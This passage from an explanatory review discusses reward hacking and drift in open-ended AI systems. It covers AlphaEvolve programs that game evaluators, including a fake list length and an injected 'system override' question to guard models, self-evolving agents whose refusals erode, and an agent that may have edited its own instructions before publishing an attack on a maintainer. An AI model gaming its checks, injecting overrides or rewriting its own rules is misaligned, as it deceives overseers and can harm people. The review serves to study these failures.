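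Hidden scores also lose some of their independence with use. Each accepted rewrite gives some information about the private data, and after enough rounds a search can fit that data even if no one has looked at it. Fresh tests would delay this, and outside benchmarks can help detect it. Tests that the agent can neither read nor alter are safer still, but they remain proxies. Zhao and colleagues ran their hidden tests on another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed a suite of over 900 programs, but that suite didn't check whether the compiler rejected invalid code. The hidden tests did, and the compiler often accepted such code. Its developers hadn't known to test for this, so keeping the old suite secret wouldn't have exposed the problem.

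### Editing the improvement procedure

The DGM's agents can change how they write code, but not how the system diagnoses failures or chooses parents. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by a team that includes Clune, removes part of this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperagents as also making the procedure that modifies the agents editable. An agent can then improve both at its task and at proposing further improvements. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the search procedure stays fixed while the programs change.

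Yu and colleagues built a system of this kind, called HADA, to design optimization algorithms. A task agent edits an algorithm's code, while a hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and can also edit its own. HADA tests each new algorithm and stores it in a tree. It chooses parents by their scores and number of children, as the DGM does.

An editable procedure removes a limit on what a search can discover, since a fixed procedure might keep proposing the same kind of change. It also makes the source of a failure harder to trace. If the hyper agent starts proposing changes that raise the score without improving the algorithm, later versions can inherit both those changes and the tendency to propose them. Comparing two versions of the algorithm would reveal only the changes.

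The location of the test therefore matters more in such a system than in the DGM. HADA's designers say the algorithm's project includes its training problems and evaluation protocol, and they let the agents edit that project. They also retrain the final algorithm for longer and test it over more runs, which should expose a lucky result. A longer test doesn't help if an agent has made the test easier, so the final evaluation needs a copy of the protocol that no agent could edit.

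## Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, stores a varied collection of the programs it evolves and scores them all with the user's evaluation function. Mathematicians have used it to look for dense packings, point sets and counterexamples. Although the programs cannot edit the evaluation function, some scored well without solving the problem, and the mathematicians often had to revise the function before it measured what they wanted.

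### How a run works

A user gives AlphaEvolve three things:

- *A problem statement* describes the goal in ordinary language and becomes part of the prompt.
- *An initial program* is usually a naive solution, with markers around the code that may change.
- *An evaluation function* runs each new program and returns one or more scores.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

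1. Pick a parent program from the database, along with other programs as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores.
3. Have a language model propose changes, each consisting of a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluation function on the result.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

AlphaEvolve's database uses ideas from MAP-Elites and island models, in which several populations evolve partly in isolation. The resulting diversity of programs helps against deception, but the score remains a fixed objective for the whole run.

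In most of the mathematical work, the evolved program searches for an answer within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than writing one down directly. Its score is that of the best object it finds. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36, and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two.

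Mathematics suits AlphaEvolve because people can check a result without trusting the program that found it. Novikov and colleagues report a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone can verify it with algebra. Reward hacking here is therefore more likely to waste a mathematician's time than to lead to a false result being published.

### A list with a false length

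In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves. One reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length."

The study doesn't print the program, but a small example shows how such a trick can work. Suppose the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 9 so that no three are evenly spaced. The best possible answer has five numbers, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 9. The evaluator uses this rule:

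score(A) = length of A, if no three numbers in A are evenly spaced, and −10,000 otherwise.

(The penalty is one of the sizes that Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* suggests for programs that fail validation.)

AlphaEvolve's users typically write their evaluators in Python, where a program can define a new type of list and specify what length it reports. An evolved program could return such a list containing only 1, 2 and 4 but reporting a length of 1,000. The evaluator would check the three numbers, find no even spacing, and give a score of 1,000. Programs that return lists with accurate lengths can't score above 5, so the search is likely to build on the one with the false length.

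This is reward hacking, because the score went up without the set of numbers getting larger. The meaning of "length" in the evaluator also changed, from the number of items to a number set by the program. Comparing the evaluator before and after the run would not reveal this, because its text stayed the same. Something similar happened in Tierra, where a parasite's jump instruction led to another program's copying routine instead of its own. The change belongs with the kind of semantic drift in which the scoring function stays fixed while the candidates change, although a single edit is enough to cause it.

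Having the evaluator count the items itself wouldn't be enough, because a new type of list can also redefine what happens when another program goes through its items. It could supply three numbers that pass the spacing check and then a thousand during the count. A safer evaluator would accept only plain text, build its own list from that text, and reject repeats and numbers outside the range. It would then check the spacing and count the items in that list, which the evolved program can't redefine.

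### Loopholes in other problems

Georgiev and colleagues also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs exploited loopholes. Some loopholes arose because an evaluator checked a continuous condition only at separate points. For example, if a function must never be negative, an evaluator might test it at a thousand points, and a program could return a function that dips below zero between them.

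Another experiment used a logic puzzle about three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one answers truthfully only when asked about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Georgiev and colleagues had cheap language models play the guards and scored each evolved program by its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

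AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. Later programs used simpler wording and then manipulation. The winning question announced a system override and ordered the guard to answer truthfully from then on, which raised the average to the full $110.

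The evaluator had therefore scored a trick above a correct solution to the puzzle. As with the false length, the program changed what a word in the test referred to. The evaluator still labelled one guard a liar, but that guard told the truth after reading the question. Georgiev and colleagues had not let the program edit the guards' instructions, but had let it send text to models that might follow new instructions.

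### Intentmaking

A user who finds a loophole can stop the run, change the evaluator and start again, so the evaluator is fixed only within a run. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a paper from the study, Bérczi (2026) points out that changing the evolved code changes the search strategy, but changing the evaluator "changes the meaning of the experiment".

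Bäuerle and colleagues use *intentmaking* to mean discovering, defining and refining a goal by running experiments and looking at the results. The participants usually had a mathematical question but didn't yet know how to express it as a score. One gave only a brief description at first because it seemed easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it.

Another participant wanted to slice all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a flat cut, such as a line across a drawing or a plane through a solid. The original score counted only the hyperplanes in complete solutions, so it didn't measure progress toward a solution with one fewer. The participant asked about partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

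In its simplest form, the new rule would be to minimize

cost = number of hyperplanes + w × number of missed edges.

Suppose the search minimizes the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty w for each missed edge, and that five hyperplanes miss three edges while six miss none. With w = 0.1, the totals are 5.3 and 6, so the search selects the incomplete answer. With w = 2, the totals are 11 and 6, so it selects the complete one. Any w above 1 ensures that the answer with the lowest total is complete, because adding a hyperplane to slice a missed edge adds 1 to the total and removes at least w.

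This revision changed the score to fit a goal the participant already had. The dialogue also made that goal more precise, because the participant had to say what an incomplete solution was worth.

### Refining a goal or following the output

A revision that changes the goal itself is harder to judge. Suppose the search keeps returning five hyperplanes that miss one edge in a hundred, and the user decides to study nearly complete slicings instead. This may be a good decision, since a failed attempt at one problem often leads mathematicians to a better one. But the user may also have lowered the standard to match what the system can produce. The new evaluator could be identical in both cases, so you can't tell from the code alone which happened.

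The user's reasons for asking the new question are better evidence. If a theorem elsewhere needs only nearly complete slicings, the question would be worth asking even if the search had returned something different. If the only reason is that the system is good at producing such slicings, the user is probably changing the question to fit the output. A colleague who hasn't seen the results could judge without bias whether the new question is interesting.

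It also helps to check how the change affects earlier results. Closing a loophole usually lowers the best score, and the change is easier to trust because the user doesn't welcome that result. A change that turns a failed run into a success needs a stronger justification. This is only a rough guide, because giving legitimate partial credit also raises some scores.

When the scored problem differs from the original question, the safest practice is to keep the original and report results for both. Georgiev and colleagues did something close to this with a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for grids of every size n, but scored it only on perfect squares. It found an optimal construction for perfect squares but performed inconsistently on other sizes. They reported both results, so readers can see that it solved a narrower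 problem than the one in the prompt.

Participants in the 2026 study struggled to keep to their original question. They accumulated dozens of slightly different experiments and had trouble telling them apart. One asked for a tree of modifications and an easier way to restore old versions. Another complained that the system's assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code when asked to update one function. The assistant could therefore change an evaluator in ways the user did not intend, and without a clear record the user might not notice how far the goal had moved.

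The assistant could also influence the goal before the search began, because it drafted all three inputs, including the evaluation function, from the user's description. Some participants rarely wrote code. If the assistant chose a convenient definition of a good solution, a user might adopt it without comparing it with others. Picbreeder's visitors weren't trying to answer a question, so they could follow whatever appeared on the screen without making a mistake, but a mathematician who does the same may end up answering a different question from the one they asked.

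### Repairing the evaluator

Bäuerle and colleagues gave users two safeguards before an expensive run. Users could test the initial program and the evaluator in a sandbox and look at the resulting scores and pictures. A critique agent, a language model with instructions based on earlier failures, checked the setup for known kinds of reward hacking.

Hacks were still common in the full runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". This is unsurprising because the critique agent looked for known patterns, and a brief test can't reproduce the thousands of programs a full run generates.

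The study describes the critique agent as effective at catching common hacks, but it gives no hacking rate with or without the agent and acknowledges that evidence for its tools is limited. Google DeepMind was also studying its own product, and everyone who wrote the study worked there. Participants could ask the development team for help and had no strict limits on computing. The finding that hacks persisted is fairly credible because the company had little reason to exaggerate it, but the safeguards' effectiveness still needs to be tested independently.

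Users did much of the repair work. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of three problems, lasting from a few hours to two days, and found that several short runs were essential for closing loopholes. He also designed evaluators to block a predictable kind of overfitting. A method for reconstructing a graph, for example, shouldn't depend on how the graph's points are numbered, so his evaluators typically shuffled such labels several times and used the worst score or one close to it. A method that worked only with a convenient numbering would then score badly.

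*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar routine in a different field, where researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They started with a small run, checked the winners on held-out measures, and investigated why those results lagged behind the optimized score before starting a larger run. They also encountered unintentional reward hacking.

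Google advises developers to fix some hacks by adjusting the weights in the score. If a score adds several parts together, AlphaEvolve may raise one part and neglect the others. Google Cloud recommends reducing that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. If programs ignore a constraint because the penalty is too small, it recommends increasing the penalty substantially. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* adds that credit for partial progress must stay safely below the true objective. In a game, points scored can break a tie between two programs with equal wins, but they should never outweigh a win.

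Changing the weights wouldn't stop the list with the false length. If the developer divided the weight on length by a thousand, a program could report a length a thousand times greater. The list would also pass several other checks that Google Cloud recommends for exploits of this kind. It uses none of the risky commands that Google Cloud suggests banning, changes no code outside the editable block, and gives the same answer when the program is run twice on the same input.

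Google Cloud also recommends hiding the scoring code from the model and testing winners on held-out data. Hiding the code would make the trick harder to design, but the search would still keep it if it appeared by chance. Held-out data helped expose the coding agents that had fitted their visible tests. It would not help here if the same evaluator did the scoring, because the list would report a length of 1,000 on the new problem too.

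Only a different evaluator or a person who looks at the answer itself can expose the false length. Participants in the study mostly judged solutions by looking at the constructions and pictures instead of reading the programs, which could be over a thousand lines long. In the toy example, a picture of the answer would show three points, not the thousand implied by the score.

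## Measured drift in languages and self-changing agents

An AlphaEvolve user can notice that a word has changed meaning by looking at what a program returns, but measuring how far the meaning has moved also requires a record of the original meaning. Researchers who study language drift have this record because they start with agents that already use a human language. They reward the agents only for completing a task, then compare the agents' later messages with what a person would have written.

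### A translation game

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game for two translation programs. Agent A receives a French sentence and writes an English message. Agent B sees only that message and has to produce the German translation. Each program first learned its half separately from translated talks, so the messages start out as English. The researchers then trained the pair together on photo captions that exist in all three languages, rewarding Agent A with

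log p(correct German sentence | English message),

where p is the probability that Agent B gives to the correct sentence after reading the message. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the message is good English.

Lee and colleagues measured success and drift separately, both with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The German score measures success, and a fall in the English score measures drift. They also limited each message to the length of the French sentence, because Agent A tended to repeat words and extra length alone lowers BLEU.

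| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the photo | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by 8.2 points. Training only Agent B gave 6.1 of those points with no drift, so most of the improvement didn't depend on Agent A's new language.

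Some words acquired new meanings, which is semantic drift in the literal sense. In one trained pair, Agent A wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, but in the printed examples Agent B correctly translated "punk" as the German for "child". The game isn't open-ended, since its task and captions never change, but Agent B, which acts as the judge, changes as it learns. Agent A's reward comes from Agent B's probabilities, so once Agent B has learned to read "punk" as "child", Agent A gets a higher reward for writing "punk".

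The remedy adds two terms to Agent A's reward. A language model rates how probable the message is as English, and a second model rates how well the message matches the photo. Both terms are needed, because with only the language model term, the messages scored slightly better as probable English than with both but were further from the human captions. They also contained many quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. Measuring drift by fluency alone would therefore have favored the version that lost more of the meaning.

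### Copying the language before it drifts

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three forms of language drift. In structural drift, agents drop parts of the grammar. In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as "punk" did. In functional drift, the words keep their meaning but no longer match what the agent does, for example when it agrees to one trade and carries out another.

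Their method needs neither photos nor a separate language model. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task with its partner for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate these messages, then let the partner adapt to the student.

The idea comes from research on how languages pass from one generation to the next. A learner who gets only a little practice picks up regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so private usages should get lost when a student copies a teacher. This depends on timing, because a teacher that trains too long has already drifted, and a student that copies it too exactly copies the drift.

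In the version of the translation game used to test seeded iterated learning, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. The main alternative, mixing the original translation examples into the training, still let the English deteriorate when the share of examples was small. Larger shares stopped the drift but left the German score 0.9 to 3.6 points below that of seeded iterated learning.

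The method limits the drift but does not remove its cause. Lu and colleagues switched the method off at three different points in training and continued with the task reward alone. Each time, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising.

Lu and colleagues suggest that this drift can be viewed as a case of catastrophic forgetting, since the agent has to retain its English while learning something new. Forgetting could explain lost grammar and repeated words, but not why two agents would settle on the same replacement for "child".

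Neither study has a control that measures how much each process contributes. One such control could give the drifted messages to the Agent B that trained with a fixed partner. This agent has learned the captions but not the private vocabulary. If it failed on a message where the drifted partner succeeded, the message would depend on a shared convention. If both failed, Agent A might have lost some English.

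### Agents that update themselves

Language drift needs a second agent to adapt to the new words, but a self-changing agent can drift alone. The change that matters most to its users may be in what it will or won't do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads somewhere the agent's designers didn't intend. The paper divides an agent into four parts that can change: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows). It compares safety before and after the change for the model, the memory and the workflow.

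| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out harmful coding requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Both sets of figures come from RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for malicious programs. The fixes were extra instructions, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

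In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It then received the malicious requests with these strategies in its prompt. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never changed, so any drop in refusals can't have come from changes to its weights, and deleting the notes would restore the original agent. But the specific strategies may not have mattered, because any long text about getting code to work might distract a model from a harmful request. Shao and colleagues could have tested this with equally long notes on something irrelevant, but they had no such condition.

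The workflow experiment has a plainer explanation than a change in values. A program optimized the workflow for ordinary coding tasks over 20 rounds, starting from a single attempt at each answer. The winning workflow made three attempts and had the model choose among them, and it tended to choose the most detailed. A refusal has little detail. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently, and the workflow outputs a refusal only when all three attempts refuse. It would then refuse

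0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 = 4.8%

of requests, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Real attempts at the same request tend to agree, so the match is partly luck, but the sum shows how refusals could almost disappear while the model stays exactly as willing to refuse as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents adopted the same habit, and their benchmark scores would not have revealed a change of this kind.

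Changes to the model itself are harder to interpret. In Absolute-Zero, one of the methods that Shao and colleagues tested, a model invents coding tasks and trains on its own solutions. It is the closest of their systems to an open-ended one because the supply of tasks has no fixed end, but its reward still has a fixed form. All the models they tested gave fewer safe answers after this training, and safety declined gradually in the two models they followed for 200 steps. Brief safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

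Another agent, which had learned to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites. Shao and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting". They may be right, but they didn't train a comparison model for equally long on ordinary coding tasks written by people. If such a model had lost as much safety, the cause would be further training in general, not self-improvement.

The two experiments on tools measure carelessness rather than drift, because neither compares an agent with an earlier version of itself. In the first, agents built on eight leading models created a tool for one task and then reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. In the second, no model refused more than 7.3% of public code projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, though one model's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69% after a single instruction to check the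 code first.

### A refund that changed the agent

Shao and colleagues also found reward hacking through memory. They wrote 40 short histories in which an action had repeatedly earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new case where that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring advice told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven leading models took the harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never took it without the memories, which is good evidence that the memories caused the behavior. Because the histories were written for the test, the figure measures how easily such memories mislead a model, not how often an agent would accumulate them.

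A smaller simulation let the memories accumulate. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten fixed queries every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

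The agent's interpretation of good service changed, even though the formula for the rating that served as its proxy stayed the same. This drift happened in one step, like the changed record-keeping in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. However, ten queries are few, and one odd customer is easier to produce in a simulation than to predict in practice.

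### Longer runs and harmless memories

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed the effects of memory for longer than earlier work, using agents that stored experiences from tasks in a simulated household. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first, then leveled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs beyond 800 steps, so the plateau may have been temporary. All the stored experiences came from harmless tasks, so the agents could not have learned the behavior from harmful instructions. It remains unclear whether they acquired a new preference for completing tasks or merely stopped applying the caution they already had.

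Forgetting is a plausible explanation for declining refusals even when the model's weights stay fixed. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose old skills whether they update their models, workflows, skills or memories. New memories, for example, can push out useful old ones or compete with them. The study deliberately measures competence, not safety. Measuring both in the same agent would be more informative. If refusals and old coding skills declined together, forgetting would be the simpler explanation, but if only refusals declined, something more specific would have changed.

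Researchers could also measure the memory directly. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a trusted reference record and computing

drift at time T = distance between E(memory at time T) and E(reference record),

where E gives a text's embedding, as in DQO's diversity reward. This could catch the slow distortion that occurs when an agent summarizes its own summaries. In the framework's example, a user's preference changes in strength as the agent repeatedly condenses it.

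The distance is itself a proxy for drift, and it can miss small edits that change the meaning. "Give refunds only with a receipt" and "give refunds even without a receipt" share a topic and most of their words, so E may place them close together, although they give opposite instructions for customers without a receipt. A memory that is reworded but still accurate could lie further from the original. Testing what the agent does with its memory, as Shao and colleagues did with the ten queries, avoids this problem but covers only the situations that someone thought to test.

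### Drift and stability on Moltbook

These agents worked alone on tasks researchers had set. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has no common task. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It is the closest to open-ended of the systems measured here, though nobody has shown that an observer would keep learning from it.

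For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of activity from about 148,000 agents. Many agents have a persona, a short description of their identity and interests. The researchers measured the similarity between embeddings of the personas and posts. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity since their first day fell from 0.509 on day one to 0.476 on day seven.

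Feng and colleagues found a larger change around each agent's most upvoted post. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their personas afterward, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They conclude that social rewards cause agents to drift from their stated identities. If so, what a persona refers to would drift while its text stayed the same.

The comparison is too weak to establish that upvotes caused the fall, because an agent slowly moving away from its persona for any other reason would show the same fall, whichever post divided its history. Dividing each history at a random post would show how much of the change was related to upvotes.

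Automated template posts for minting a digital token also made up 57.2% of posts in the data, and 96% of those on February 9. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.4 to its persona and its minting posts have 0.1. If it starts minting after its most popular post, and half of its later posts are templates, the average similarity of those later posts drops to 0.25 even though its ordinary posts haven't changed. Feng and colleagues don't say that they removed these templates before testing for drift.

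The agents' posts may also have had little similarity to their personas to begin with. When the researchers paired posts and comments with randomly chosen personas, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than the 0.345 that the 9,214 agents averaged before their most popular posts. The samples differ, since the second figure excludes comments, but if a persona never described an agent's posts, we can't learn much about how the agent changed by comparing the two.

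Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the same site and found mostly stability. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and compared the averages. After an early burst of growth, the similarity between days stayed close to its maximum of 1. Individual posts still differed greatly, and new phrases kept replacing old ones, so the agents weren't all converging on one topic. They also report that agents barely responded to feedback or to the agents they talked with.

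The average can stay stable even when individual agents drift a lot. If a chess agent takes up knitting while a knitting agent takes up chess, both have abandoned their personas but the average hasn't changed. The finding about feedback, however, conflicts with the claim that upvotes change what agents write. Li and colleagues ask the better question here, because they count a change as social only if it exceeds the drift that would have happened anyway. But if their data include February 9, the stable average is puzzling, because almost all of that day's posts were minting templates and should have stood out. The two teams may have collected or filtered posts differently.

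Neither study separates drift from forgetting, and on Moltbook a person may also have intervened. One early estimate, which Feng and colleagues don't use, attributed 54% of activity to people posing as agents. Moltbook is also limited as evidence about isolated societies of agents, because people write the personas there and can instruct their agents at any time. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) cites the site in arguing that an isolated society can't keep evolving without losing its safety, but the two closed systems it also examines are more relevant.

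### An agent that may have edited its own instructions

The 54% estimate appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a blog post about a single agent. Its author, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In early 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published an article attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents that stores an agent's character in a file named SOUL.md. The default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it.

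Rathbun's file contained the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", which could help explain the attack. The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, didn't know when these lines were added or changed. The agent may therefore have added them itself, perhaps after spending time on Moltbook. If it did, the instructions drifted rather than the agent's interpretation of them.

The evidence for this is thin. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The 75% includes both the case where the operator wrote the file and the case where the agent edited it. He doesn't estimate these separately, though he suspects a mixture. Some lines read like a model's writing, while others have spelling mistakes that suggest a person. Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the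 file has no public history.

Other reports add little independent support. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* covers the operator's statement, and the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post under a heading that includes the word "allegedly". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) nonetheless cites Shambaugh for "documented cases of personality drift", which is more than he claims. The case is an anecdote about what such a configuration permits, with no measurements and no control.

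Saving a dated copy of the file after every edit, with a note of who made the edit, would have settled the question. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of this kind for any agent that can modify itself, and human review whenever it tries to change its basic goals. The only safeguard against unnoticed edits in OpenClaw's default file was an instruction to tell the user about changes, which the agent could also edit.

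## Whether an alignment check stays valid as novelty continues

A log of every edit can show when an agent changed its own instructions, but only after the fact. Designers would like to know in advance whether passing an alignment check today will still mean anything after the system has produced another thousand new things. One argument is that it won't, because a system that never stops producing novelty will eventually produce something the check doesn't cover. This argument depends on more than novelty.

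### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs or papers. After seeing t of them, the observer uses some model of the system to predict a later artifact, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is novel for this observer if

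for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stopped learning at time t would therefore always have something still to come that is even harder to predict. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given later artifact. The system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

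Their example of a system that meets both conditions is a research laboratory, with a student at another laboratory as the observer. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper helps the student predict the next. A television showing random static, which can trap a curious agent, fails the novelty condition because once the observer has learned the odds for each pixel, no later screen is harder to predict than any other.

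Hughes and colleagues use a television that someone keeps switching to a new random channel as an example of a system that is novel but not learnable. The system isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Its novelty is less clear, because if every channel is drawn from the same distribution, a frozen observer should expect the same error on the thousandth channel as on the tenth. A clearer example is a device that prints a random number between −T and T at step T. The best guess is always 0, and the average squared error is T²/3, however much history the observer has seen.

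Real systems meet the novelty condition only for a while. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, stopped surprising people after about a month of training. The argument about alignment checks still applies, since one bad artifact within that month would be enough.

### The certification argument

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt this definition and add a second kind of error, the alignment loss. It measures how far an artifact departs from human values, according to the observer's model at time t, written M_t. An artifact passes the check if its expected alignment loss is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

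E[L(M_t, A_t′)] ≤ ε and E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > ε,

where L is the alignment loss and A_t′ and A_t* are the artifacts produced at the two later times. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, next week's artifact might score 0.04 and pass, while next year's scores 0.3.

Sheth and colleagues concede that this failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it also requires a notion of human values. Nor does the failure require novelty. For example, a vending machine that gives correct change on even days and too little on odd days meets their condition for failure, even though its behavior is easy to predict.

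The formula also uses the same observer for both artifacts, so it describes a later artifact that today's observer would reject if shown it. A later artifact that today's observer would wrongly accept is more dangerous, because nothing would flag the error. The images that fooled AlexNet were failures of this kind.

### Novelty within a harmless class

A simple machine shows that novelty can continue without any alignment failure. It displays a whole number, starting at 0, and at each step it tosses a coin and adds or subtracts 1. If an observer stopped watching at step t, their best guess is that the number has not changed. The average squared error of that guess at step T is T − t, which keeps growing, so the machine is novel. An observer who watched until a later step t′ has an average squared error of only T − t′, so the machine is also learnable.

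The machine meets both conditions exactly for as long as it runs, and the numbers it displays are harmless. The check "this machine can only display whole numbers" always remains valid because it covers everything the machine can do, not just what it has done so far.

The machine is dull, which suggests that the definition is too broad, as other formal criteria were when they admitted Hintze's wandering agents. But its safety doesn't come from its dullness, since a program that designs wallpaper could surprise people for years without being able to produce anything worse than an ugly pattern.

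The certification argument must therefore also assume that the system can produce harmful artifacts and that its chance of producing one doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the chance is at least 0.1% at every step, whatever happened before. The probability of getting through 1,000 steps without a harmful artifact is then at most 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 5,000 steps it is below 1%. Another system could be equally novel, but if its chance starts at 0.1% and halves at every step, the probability that it ever produces a harmful artifact is below 0.2%.

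An agent that can run commands and use the internet can take harmful actions, so the open question is how the probability of harm changes over time. Sheth and colleagues argue from unpredictability, since an observer assigns lower and lower probability to what a novel system will produce. But artifacts can be unpredictable in ways unrelated to harm, as the displayed number is. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* offers a stronger premise for isolated societies of agents. It compares safety constraints to a high-energy state that a closed system inevitably leaves, because going along with the conversation takes less effort. This is an analogy with physics rather than a derivation, and measurements of drift on Moltbook conflict too much to support "inevitably".

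Designers can also try to make the premise false by restricting what a system can reach. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that if a system starts only from authorized information and uses only permitted reasoning steps, its answers stay within the set of conclusions those steps can produce from that information. This restriction still allows new conclusions, including harmless ones that a ban on all new content would rule out. But a system that stays within the set can still be dangerous if the set contains dangerous conclusions. For example, facts that are harmless individually can combine into instructions for a weapon.

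Observers who keep learning can revise their alignment check, which offers some hope. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system people could no longer understand would stop being open-ended for them. But people may learn to predict a system's usual output and still overlook its faults. AlphaZero taught itself to play Go far better than any person, yet programs modeled on it lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that novelty and learnability provide "no guarantee of coverage".

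### A check that expired

In the certification argument, the artifacts change but the judge stays the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where a program stays the same and the rules around it change in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*.

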